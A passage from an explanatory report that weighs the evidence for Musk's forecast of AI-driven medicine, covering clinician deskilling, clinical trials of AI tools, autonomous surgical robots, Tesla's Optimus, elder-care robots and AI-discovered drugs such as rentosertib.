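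Doctors might also lose skills after getting used to AI. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish colonoscopy centers. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found growths called adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterward. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second group.

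However, the researchers didn't randomly assign patients or doctors. Sánchez objects that the patients may have differed between the two periods, or that detection may have changed for another reason, such as the season. If the people examined without AI in the second period had fewer growths, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were just as skilled. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but three months is too short to tell whether it lasts. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost skill.

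In the Kenyan clinics, by contrast, clinical officers with AI Consult apparently learned to avoid the mistakes it flagged. The share of their visits in which the first check produced a red warning fell from 45 to 35 percent during the study. Clinicians may learn more from AI Consult than from colonoscopy software because it comments after they have made a decision, whereas colonoscopy software highlights growths while doctors are still looking.

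Lost skills would do the most damage when the AI is unavailable, such as during a power cut or a cyberattack. They would also leave fewer people who can tell when the AI is wrong. Musk might accept that risk because he expects machines to do nearly all the work eventually. Until then, though, hospitals will rely on doctors to supervise the machines.

### Do fewer patients die?

One large trial, of 15,965 hospital patients treated by 39 doctors, found that AI can save lives. Software read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the doctor if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the group with warnings had died, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. That is about one life saved for every 143 patients. The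 reduction was mostly among patients the software had classified as high-risk, as we would expect if the warnings were responsible.

The software alerted doctors to patients they should worry about, and the doctors and nurses chose and provided the treatment. It was not a language model and didn't recommend treatments. The patients were in a hospital, where staff could act on a warning quickly. The patients were also much sicker than people who visit a clinic, so there were enough deaths for the researchers to detect a difference.

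The table compares results from the trials that counted cases of disease with those that followed what happened to patients.

| What researchers counted | With AI | Without AI | Could easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | No |
| Patients with an adenoma found (685-patient trial) | 54.8% | 40.4% | No |
| Breast cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Yes |
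| Failed treatments, Kenyan clinics | 2.2% | 2.0% | Yes |
| Deaths or hospital stays, Kenyan clinics | 0.3% | 0.4% | Yes |
| Deaths within 90 days, heart tracing trial | 3.6% | 4.3% | No |

AI has also saved time, though not everywhere. Software that spots blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts the stroke team cut about 11 minutes from the wait for a procedure to remove the clot. Brain cells die quickly during a stroke, so faster treatment should help, but the trial, with 243 treated patients, was too small to show whether more of them recovered. In Kenya, the typical visit took 11 minutes with or without AI. Few of these trials looked at complications, partly because serious ones are so rare that researchers would need many more patients to count them.

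For language models, there is very little evidence from real care. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) counted 11,628 publications on language models in medicine between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 84 were randomized trials, and many of the rest tested models on questions or written cases. Musk's forecast depends on systems that act with some independence. These were the fastest-growing topic, with 678 publications, but only seven of those were trials or observational studies.

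The trials also lag behind the technology. The typical randomized trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, and 62 percent tested one from a family that its developer had stopped updating. Slow research is part of the reason, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues also blame the researchers' choice of model, because among studies of model families still in development, randomized trials were no further behind than other studies. They suggest designing trials that let researchers switch to a newer model partway through.

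Today's models would probably do better in these trials than GPT-4o did. They give more accurate answers, and some may be better at drawing out facts that patients forget to mention. But GPT-4o could already identify nearly every condition in the Oxford scenarios, and most of its red warnings in Kenya were sound. Much of the failure came afterward, when people misunderstood the advice, ignored it or never started treatment. A more intelligent model could help with some of that by explaining its advice more clearly or checking whether the patient had filled a prescription.

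## Can robots operate on and care for patients?

In the trials of AI in real care, people did nearly all the physical work. For example, software flagged a dangerous heart tracing, and doctors and nurses then treated the patient. For Musk's forecast to come true, machines must do this work better than the surgeons and nurses he can hire. Robots have performed short parts of operations on live animals without a surgeon steering them. In hospitals, though, surgeons still control the robots, and Tesla hasn't delivered an Optimus robot to a customer.

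### Who moves the instruments?

Surgical autonomy is how much of an operation a robot decides and performs without a surgeon controlling it. Researchers often rank it from level 0 to level 5 by analogy with self-driving cars, as *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* explains. Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues published a version for medical robots in 2017, which runs roughly like this:

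| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Makes every movement and decision |
| 1 | Steadies or limits the instruments | Stays in control throughout |
| 2 | Performs a set task, such as a row of stitches | Chooses the task, starts it and watches |
| 3 | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Chooses or approves the plan |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions and operates | Supervises |
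| 5 | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

Most commercial surgical robots are still at level 0, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. The best known is Intuitive's da Vinci. The surgeon sits at a console, watches video from a camera inside the patient and moves two handles. The robot's arms copy the movements with thin instruments that enter the body through small cuts. Surgeons used the da Vinci for about 3.15 million procedures in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

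Almost a quarter of operations in the United States involve a robot, and a surgeon controls its every movement, according to Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025). This was still true in September 2026, Nordqvist reported in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (2026). That month, Intuitive announced European clearance for force feedback, which lets surgeons feel how hard the instruments are pressing. Such improvements may make a good surgeon better, but they do little to ease the shortage of surgeons, because each operation still needs one.

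Musk's forecast needs at least level 4. At level 4, a doctor would still have to supervise, so treating everyone on Earth would take either level 5 or doctors who can each supervise many robots at once.

### Musk's two examples

Musk cites LASIK eye surgery and Neuralink's implanting robot as examples of machines that surpass the human hand. Before the eye surgery, a doctor measures the eye, and a computer calculates how much tissue to remove at each point of the cornea, the clear front surface. The surgeon then opens a thin flap in the cornea, and a laser reshapes the tissue underneath, usually in less than a minute. A camera tracks the eye so the beam can follow it. No surgeon could do this with a hand-held laser, so Musk is right that a machine can be more precise than the best human.

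But the laser never has to work out what to do next. The cornea is on the surface of the eye, where instruments can measure it exactly, and it has no blood vessels that could bleed into the laser's path. The surgeon also decides whether the patient should have the operation.

Neuralink's robot has the harder job of inserting electrodes into the brain. Musk wrote on X in April 2025 that the company had to use a robot because people couldn't insert them fast or precisely enough. The electrodes sit on threads thinner than a hair. After a neurosurgeon opens the skull, the robot's cameras locate the blood vessels on the brain's surface, and a needle places the threads between them. The brain moves slightly with each heartbeat and breath, so the robot must adjust as it works. Still, it repeats the same small movement in one exposed patch of tissue.

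Precision also didn't guarantee a good result. In the weeks after Neuralink's first human operation, in January 2024, some of the implant's threads slipped out of the patient's brain. The company recovered the lost performance by changing its software.

Most operations don't allow such a complete plan. Soft organs stretch and slide when an instrument pulls on them, so a scan from the day before can't show exactly where they will be. Each breath moves the organs in the upper belly. Blood can cover the vessel the surgeon needs to close. Anatomy also varies from person to person. In a gallbladder removal, the surgeon has to find and cut a small tube called the cystic duct. In some people it lies so close to the main bile duct that surgeons occasionally cut the wrong one, which can lead to further operations and lasting liver damage.

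### Eight gallbladders at Johns Hopkins

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University ran the best-known test of an autonomous surgical robot on one part of gallbladder removal, closing and cutting two tubes, the cystic duct and the artery beside it. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that their system, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, did this on eight pig organs outside the body without human intervention.

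The robot had to complete 17 tasks. It had to grasp the neck of the gallbladder, put three clips on the first tube and cut it, then clip and cut the second tube the same way. After each clip or cut, the instrument returned to its starting position so it could get a new clip or someone could change the tool.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team collected the training data. Two research assistants steered a research version of the da Vinci through the tasks on 34 pig organs. They recorded more than 18,000 demonstrations in about 20 hours, or roughly four seconds each. To get many demonstrations from one organ, they used clips that didn't lock and stopped the scissors before they closed, making the real cut only at the end. A surgical resident had trained the assistants, but they weren't clinicians, so a robot can apparently learn at least this step from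 people who aren't surgeons.

The assistant began some demonstrations by deliberately putting an instrument in the wrong place, then showed how to recover and finish the task. The robot learned from these recordings to correct its own mistakes.

The software has two parts. The upper part uses the camera images to choose an instruction in words, such as the next task. It also checks for errors and, if it finds one, replaces the task with a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The lower part turns the instruction and the images into movements of the robot's arms. A person can also give corrections by speaking to the robot.

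Videos on the project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), show the robot recovering from three mistakes without help. In one case, the clip applier reached for both tubes at once, and the upper part redirected it to a single tube. In another, the clip applier overshot its target, and in the third, the gripper missed the gallbladder.

Recovering from mistakes is important because errors add up in a long operation. If a robot succeeded at each of the 17 tasks 99 percent of the time but could never recover from a mistake, it would complete all 17 in about 84 percent of cases. At 95 percent per task, it would complete them all in about 42 percent.

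The robot succeeded in all eight attempts. Axel Krieger, who led the laboratory, said they "did not think" they could do eight in a row, according to Courthouse News' *Robot at Johns Hopkins performs first autonomous surgery* (2025). But eight attempts is a small sample, and a robot that succeeded only 69 percent of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of eight straight successes. The robot was also slower than a surgeon, though its results were comparable, according to The Independent.

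People did much of the preparation for the surgery that headlines say a robot performed by itself. In the training organs, they had already cut away the surrounding tissue to expose the two tubes, the stage at which a surgeon must tell the cystic duct from the main bile duct. A third robot arm and a rack held the organ in place, and a clamp kept bile from leaking. Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10 percent of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct, but a surgeon would still have to treat patients with such anatomy. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* adds that the robot still had routine help from people.

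John McGrath, a British expert on robotic surgery, called the results "impressive" but said autonomous surgery was still a long way from use in patients, according to Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming*. A dead organ doesn't breathe, move or bleed. The robot still performed well when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, but dyed tissue is much easier to deal with than a vessel that keeps bleeding.

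### From dead organs to live animals

Robots had operated on live animals before SRT-H. In 2022, an earlier Johns Hopkins robot called STAR stitched together the cut ends of a live pig's intestine. It relied on engineers' planning rules and on markers attached to the tissue. In late 2025, the Chinese University of Hong Kong announced the first live-animal test of a system that automated several surgical tasks (CUHK, 2025). The robot had learned in simulation to pull tissue aside, pick up gauze and place clips.

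A whole operation may be the hardest thing to automate, because the robot has to keep track of what is happening for much longer. Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, automated one job from beginning to end, using a robot to control the camera while surgeons removed kidneys from live pigs. The robot worked out which stage the operation had reached and where the surgeon was probably looking, then moved the camera to match. The view was steadier than with a human assistant. Such a robot would take over the assistant's camera work, but a surgeon would still have to operate.

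Yee and colleagues in Seoul reported in September 2026 that they had trained a robot to remove the appendix and tried it on four live rabbits.

 

Two robot arms held ordinary surgical instruments. In each rabbit, the surgeon placed the instruments and handed over control. The robot then had to grasp and lift the appendix, bring up the second instrument and cut with an electric current. It succeeded in three of the four rabbits, taking 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, one arm had started in an awkward position, so a safety limit stopped it before the robot had touched anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive and apparently well a week later.

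The surgeon also had to press a key to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in. The software was supposed to recognize the phase from the video, but it agreed with the surgeon only about a quarter of the time, so the robot couldn't reliably determine when to make the movements it could perform.

The way this robot learned partly supports the argument that robots could pool surgical experience. Yee and colleagues attached small sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four other live rabbits, without using a robot. In a sample of American hospital stays from 2012 to 2019, surgeons did about three-quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations by hand. If hospitals recorded such operations this way, robots could learn from operations on many human patients before operating on any.

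Two other results suggest that this would be harder than it sounds. Practice on dead rabbits helped only when the team had few recordings from live ones, so dead tissue may be a poor substitute for real operations. The team also found that a robot could get better at predicting the surgeon's recorded movements while becoming more dangerous. In one set of simulated tests, as the researchers retrained more of the vision software, the average prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument strayed more than a centimeter from its entry point rose from 6 to 69 percent. Engineers who sent every robot the update with the lowest prediction error could therefore make all of them more dangerous.

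### A humanoid at the operating table

None of these robots was a humanoid. Musk wants a humanoid because it could use the tools and rooms that hospitals already have. Liang, Thareja and colleagues tested that idea with the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid. Their paper, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (July 2026), reports that the robot removed the gallbladders of two live pigs.

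A surgeon at a console controlled the humanoid throughout, so this was level 0 surgery with a new kind of robot. The humanoid was also less precise than hospital robots, which are accurate to about 1 millimeter. The tip of its instrument was off by about 1.3 millimeters when tracing a straight line and about 10 millimeters when tracing a circle 8 centimeters across. These errors are hard to reconcile with a surgeon's statement in UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* that the humanoid is just as precise.

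Thirteen surgeons also tried a standard training exercise, moving pegs across a board and back. They averaged about 15 minutes with the hand-held instruments tested, 9 minutes with the humanoid and 2 minutes with a da Vinci, a robot built for surgery.

In the first pig, the surgeon spent 56 minutes actively controlling the robot, and the team had to recalibrate or reposition it eight times. The second took 32 minutes and four repositionings. The pigs' breathing shifted the points where the instruments entered the body, and the robot itself drifted slightly and sometimes overheated. People placed the clips by hand because the humanoid had no instrument for it. In the second pig, the surgeon dealt with some spilled bile and slight bleeding from the liver. The four team members who answered a survey rated the system's readiness for patients at 2.5 out of 5.

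The university's press release says that two humanoids working side by side performed the second operation. But Liang and colleagues report that a second robot helped only in the first operation, and only briefly, and that people did most of the assisting in both operations.

The project's speed is the best evidence for Musk's claim. The surgeon Shanglei Liu told Cockerill (2026), in *World First*, that it took nine months to get from the idea to live surgery, while the first surgical robots took decades. He also expects the technique to improve much faster than they did. But the team could build on those decades of work, and it borrowed much of its console from the da Vinci research system.

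### Optimus

Tesla has repeatedly missed its target dates for its humanoid robot, Optimus. *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans* (The Independent) and *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) report Musk's earlier forecasts.

| Musk's forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| First production models possibly in 2023 (said in 2022) | Tesla reported the start of production in Fremont, California, in October 2026 |
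| Sales to begin in 2026 (said in 2024) | Tesla plans the first customer deliveries for late 2027 |
| "High production" for other companies, "hopefully" in 2026 | Musk expects large-scale production around the last quarter of 2027 |

Customer deliveries of Tesla's Optimus robots are still about a year away in December 2026, although the first production models were supposedly due within about a year in 2022. However, Tesla is now making the robots. Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026) reported that it was building several hundred a week by September 2026. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) reported that the company's October update called the Fremont operation an "Early Ramp" and gave no production target.

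Tesla wants the Fremont line to be able to make a million robots a year, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). That is about 19,000 a week. If "several hundred" means 400 a week, output would have to grow almost fiftyfold. The world has over a million surgeons, so even if every robot went to a hospital, Tesla would need about a year at full capacity to build one for each surgeon. Musk repeated the late 2027 date in December but didn't say how many robots "at scale" would mean, according to Hale's *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (2026).

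Musk said in January that early production of Optimus would be "agonizingly slow" and later "insanely fast". Tesla's experience with the Model 3 car partly supports this. He wanted to make 5,000 a week by December 2017, and the company reached that rate about half a year late, in the summer of 2018. But a car factory builds a product that already works, while Tesla still has to make Optimus more capable as well as increase production.

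Optimus's abilities are still limited. At the opening of Tesla's Los Angeles diner in July 2025, an Optimus scooped popcorn and waved at visitors. Lambert's September article says that the robot's hands break and that its AI can't generalize, so a robot that has learned a job in one setting may fail when the objects or surroundings change. That would be a serious weakness in a surgical robot, since no two patients are the same. Lambert reported in October that other makers of humanoids, including XPeng and Boston Dynamics, face similar problems.

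Fragile hands may matter less in surgery than they seem to. Liang and colleagues fixed the instruments to their humanoid's wrists and used a small motor to open and close them, so the robot didn't need its fingers. A surgical Optimus could do the same. But the more a hospital adapts a humanoid to one job, the less reason it has to choose the humanoid over a special-purpose machine that is already more precise.

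### Lifting, washing and feeding

Nurses and care workers have to use their hands to turn patients over, wash them, help them to the toilet and catch them when they stumble. A robot doing this work would need to be both strong and gentle, because the force that lifts a heavy man can break an old woman's arm. It would also have to cope when a patient pulls away, falls asleep or grabs it.

Hospital robots mainly carry supplies and help with administration, according to Liang and colleagues. Most don't touch patients. The San Diego team hopes its humanoid will first fetch tools for surgeons and clean up after operations. UC San Diego's *The robot will see you now* shows the same kind of robot holding an ultrasound probe over a patient, but says humanoids won't relieve the shortage of health workers "anytime in the near future".

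Robots in elder care have mostly provided company rather than physical care. The best-studied is Paro, a Japanese robot that looks like a baby seal and responds to touch and sound. In 2017 Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a randomized trial of 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes. Paro improved mood and agitation somewhat compared with usual care. But some residents got a Paro with its robotic features switched off, and the working version did better only at keeping people engaged. Much of the benefit seems to have come from having something soft to hold.

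Japanese nursing homes have also tried robots that help staff lift residents and monitor them at night. Karen Eggleston and colleagues found in 2021 that homes with robots tended to employ more care workers than those without. The robots apparently supported staff rather than replacing them, although homes that were already growing may have been more likely to buy robots.

Daily care is at least as important to Musk's claim as surgery. Most people have few operations, but many need months or years of daily help at the end of their lives. A billionaire can pay for several nurses around the clock, so a robot would have to be very good to improve on that. For someone who has nobody to help them, even a robot that could only get them out of bed safely would be a great improvement.

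### Is three years credible?

Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, told The Independent that Musk's January forecast that Optimus would surpass the best surgeons in three years "is not credible". He expects robot doctors to come into use, but not widely for "many, many years".

One of Caplan's objections is that patients vary too much for robots to be programmed accurately. That was a good objection to older surgical robots. In *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot*, Ji Woong Kim says their programs specified their exact movements, much like those of robots that weld cars. The objection is weaker against SRT-H, which learned from examples and coped with eight organs it had never encountered. Kim believes that researchers could train a robot for any kind of surgery in the same way. But nobody programmed or trained SRT-H for unusual anatomy, so Caplan's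 objection still applies to patients who have it, and they are the ones who most need a good surgeon.

Caplan also says that robots are unlikely to master heart, brain, bone, plastic and children's surgery all at once, and that repairing burns and injuries borders on art. Musk would presumably reply that skills transfer, as they have in language models, where one system can learn many subjects. Surgical robots haven't yet shown this. The team in Seoul had to retrain its robot from scratch even to move from dead rabbits to live ones.

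Caplan made a comparison with driving, saying that robots still couldn't drive taxis safely through city streets, but Waymo's driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in several American cities. Google began that project in 2009, though, so the last stage of development can take a long time.

His most persuasive reason is that it will take years to compare outcomes. Suppose surgeons cause a serious injury in 3 of every 1,000 operations, and a robot would cause 6. Researchers would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A thousand robots each operating once a day could treat that many in eight days, but no hospital should let a thousand unproven robots operate at once. It also takes years to learn whether a cancer has returned or an artificial hip has lasted, and even a very intelligent machine can't shorten that wait.

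Experts have often underestimated AI. In 2021, forecasters in a contest run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best model to score about 13 percent on a set of competition math problems by mid-2022. It scored 50 percent. Kim said something similar about his own field, telling The Robot Report that surgical autonomy "once felt far-off" but is now viable.

Forecasts about medicine and robots have sometimes been too optimistic. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and want more of them. In 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it did not. AI's progress in mathematics is a poor guide to its progress in surgery, because a model can attempt millions of problems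 in a day and check its answers at once, while a surgical robot has to learn from living tissue, and the result isn't known until it is clear whether the patient has recovered.

Caplan is therefore probably right about the date, though "many, many years" may be too cautious. Musk's schedule would require robots to progress from removing an appendix in three of four rabbits, with a surgeon telling them when to start each phase, to outperforming the best human surgeons by the end of 2028.

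## Can AI find treatments that nobody has today?

For diseases that no amount of money can cure today, such as Alzheimer's or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), Musk's claim depends on new treatments. AI has helped researchers design drugs that are now in the last stage of human trials, but by late November 2026 neither the American nor the European drug regulator had approved a drug that AI discovered. So far AI has mostly sped up the work before the trials.

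### How a drug reaches patients

Drug researchers usually start with a target, most often a protein involved in the disease. They then look for a molecule that attaches to the target and changes what it does, for example by blocking it. Chemists make and test many versions of the molecule, because a useful drug must also reach the right organ, last long enough in the body and not affect similar proteins. Researchers test the best version in cells and animals before trials in people can begin. The whole process commonly takes 10 to 15 years.

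AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) typical figures for the three phases of human trials:

| Phase | People | Main question | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
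| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

Multiplied together, the three rates give a drug entering phase 1 about a 6 percent chance of getting through phase 3. BIO, the drug industry's trade group, estimated a similar overall rate of about 8 percent for 2011 to 2020, although it found that more than half of the drugs that entered phase 3 passed it.

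AI can speed up the search for both the target and the molecule. The drug company Insilico Medicine reports in its article *AI Meets IPF* that its software has cut the average time from starting a project to choosing a molecule for trials to 13 months, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years.

The saving is limited because most of the time goes into later work. Suppose a drug takes four years to reach human trials and another eight to get through them and the regulator's review. If AI did the first four years' work instantly, patients would still wait eight years. If AI speeds up work that takes a share p of the total time by a factor of s, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. In this example p is one-third, so the process can never become more than 1.5 times as fast, however large s is.

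AI could help much more by choosing drugs that fail less often. Many drugs fail in phase 2 because researchers picked the wrong target, so the drug blocks the protein as intended but the patient doesn't get better.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib has gone further in trials than any other drug for which AI found both the target and the molecule. Insilico developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. About 5 million people have it, and they live an average of three to four years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* from PUMCH, a Beijing hospital whose doctors led the drug's first trial in patients. Existing drugs slow the scarring but can't stop or reverse it, so a rich patient can buy little that a poor one can't, except a lung transplant.

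Insilico's PandaOmics software searched data on genes and proteins for a drug target and picked TNIK, an enzyme involved in scarring in several organs, according to Saintsing in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*. A second program, Chemistry42, generated possible drugs and filtered them for effectiveness, safety and feasibility. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the molecules had to form hydrogen bonds with a particular spot on the enzyme and fill a deep pocket in it. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Saintsing that going from choosing the target to the final safety studies before human trials took about 18 months.

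*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients. The researchers randomly assigned 71 people in China to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. During treatment, 71 percent of patients on the placebo had at least one side effect or other medical problem, compared with 72 to 83 percent of those on the drug.

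The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in the 18 patients who took the highest single dose and fell by an average of 20.3 milliliters in the 17 who took a placebo. People with this disease typically lose around 200 milliliters a year without treatment, so the gain in the high-dose group would be impressive if it is real.

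However, the groups were so small that the gain may not be real. The plausible range for the average change was a gain of 11 to 186 milliliters on the drug, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 on the placebo. A rough calculation from those ranges suggests the true difference between the groups could be anything from slightly below zero to nearly 250 milliliters. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls the improvement statistically significant compared with the placebo, but the published ranges show only that patients on the drug improved from their own starting point.

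Only 12 of the 18 patients on that dose (67 percent) finished the treatment, compared with 88 percent of the placebo group, according to Buntz's *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (2025). Seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, one of the existing drugs. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that quality-of-life results were "largely inconclusive", although coughing improved at the highest dose.

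Patients who took no other drug for the scarring gained the most, 187.8 milliliters on average. Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who was not involved in the trial, told Saintsing that rentosertib seemed to add nothing for patients already taking existing drugs, and that he would want to know why before starting a larger trial. He also said Insilico had used much the same biological pathways, data and laboratory tests as the rest of the industry, whose drugs for this disease have mostly failed in late trials. If so, AI may have only made the usual search faster. But one of the industry's other drugs, nerandomilast, has since succeeded, and the FDA approved it for the disease in October 2025.

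Insilico went ahead with a phase 3 trial of rentosertib and announced on September 9 that the first patient had received a dose (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The company plans to enroll 320 patients at 47 centers in China, treat them for 52 weeks and compare how fast their lung capacity declines, according to *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026). The first patient won't finish until September 2027, and the trial can't end until a year after the last one joins. The drug took 18 months to design, but Insilico began testing it in people in late 2021, so it will have spent at least six years in human trials. Even if the trial succeeds, the drug might only slow patients' decline.

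### A psoriasis pill and a disputed label

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. The FDA expects to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In a phase 3 trial, it completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients within 16 weeks, compared with 14 percent for Sotyktu, an approved pill that blocks the same enzyme, TYK2.

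Whether AI discovered zasocitinib depends on what counts as AI. IntuitionLabs traces the drug to physics-based modeling that the companies Nimbus and Schrödinger began around 2016, against a target that other researchers had already validated. Such software calculates the forces between atoms to estimate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. Nimbus also used some machine learning, which instead finds patterns in data about earlier molecules. The chemists already knew which enzyme they wanted to block, TYK2. The main difficulty was to avoid also blocking three very similar enzymes, according to Extrapolations, a Schrödinger website. Graham Heap of Takeda, which now owns the drug, told Dermatology Times that AI let researchers design and screen far more compounds.

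Approval of zasocitinib would also provide little support for Musk's claim. A billionaire with psoriasis can already get injected antibodies that often clear the skin completely, so zasocitinib, which is a pill, would mainly be more convenient.

AI has had one clear success with an old drug. In February 2020, researchers at the company BenevolentAI used its software to search for existing medicines that might help against Covid-19, and they suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill. Large trials later found that it reduced deaths among hospital patients, and the FDA approved it for them in May 2022. Going from suggestion to approval took only 27 months because doctors already knew the right dose range and the main side effects, but this approach works only if a suitable drug already exists.

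An anonymous website, *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, puts the total at zero. It counts a treatment only if AI chose or designed both the target and the molecule, a regulator has approved it, and it cures patients. Musk's claim doesn't require that much. A drug that gave someone with ALS ten more good years would be far better than anything a billionaire can buy now, even if it didn't cure them. But no drug that AI discovered has done that either, and Primack and Rychlewski (2026) make a broader claim in the title of their paper, *AI is not yet driving drug development*.

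The newest software is also too recent to have produced results in patients. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, released a drug design system in February 2026 that makes predictions in seconds that once took days of simulation, according to Dubach's *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds*. As of November, the company had not yet given any of its molecules to a human.

### How often do these drugs succeed?

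*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) counted how many drugs from AI companies had passed each trial phase. In phase 1, 21 of 24 (88 percent) succeeded, well above the usual 70 percent or less. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, close to the usual rate.

If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 88 percent and changed nothing else, a drug's chance of getting through all three phases would rise from about 6 to about 8 percent, a real but modest improvement. It makes sense that AI would help more with phase 1, because software can learn from thousands of earlier molecules which chemical structures tend to be toxic, while success in phase 2 depends more on understanding the disease.

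These numbers are also weak evidence. With only ten drugs in phase 2, the true success rate could plausibly be from 12 to 74 percent, so AI-designed drugs might be much better than others or much worse. A company that works on well-understood targets will have fewer surprises in phase 1, with or without AI. Passing a phase often means that the company chose to continue, and a small firm with one promising drug has a strong incentive to do so. The numbers are also biased against current AI, because the drugs counted came from software that is now several years old.

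The failures include a cancer drug from Exscientia and BenevolentAI's own treatment for dermatitis, according to Buntz. Verge Genomics used machine learning to find a new target for ALS, but gave up on the resulting drug in December 2024 after an early trial found no benefit. By July 2025, 117 drugs that companies developed with help from AI had entered human trials, so the next few years should produce much better estimates.

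### The case for curing most diseases

Musk didn't explain in December how superintelligence would deal with nearly all diseases, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic has offered an explanation in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He expected this to include preventing Alzheimer's and cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more. RIA Novosti, the Russian news agency, summarized this as a prediction that AI will cure both diseases within a decade, but Amodei's five to ten years start only once AI is better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

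Amodei argues that such an AI would do a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out. Millions of copies could work at once. He also thinks a few discoveries, such as gene editing, drive much of the progress in biology, and that more talent would produce such discoveries sooner.

Running many projects at once helps even if each will probably fail. If 50 drugs for the same disease each had an independent 6 percent chance of getting through trials, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.94^50, or about 95 percent.

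But the drugs' chances of working are not independent if they all depend on the same theory. Companies spent decades on Alzheimer's drugs that attack amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Most failed, and the few that worked slowed the disease only modestly. A better scientist would try several theories, so Amodei could reply that AI would avoid this mistake.

A shortage of patients is harder to avoid. At the usual rates, about 12 of the 50 drugs would reach phase 3. If each phase 3 trial needed 1,000 people, the trials would need about 12,000 in all. Only about 30,000 Americans have ALS at any time, and many of them are too ill to take part.

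Some people in the drug industry don't believe the timetable. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Dogum is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases in the next ten years ("It's just not going to happen"), though he is optimistic that it will lead to better drugs.

### Can trials go faster?

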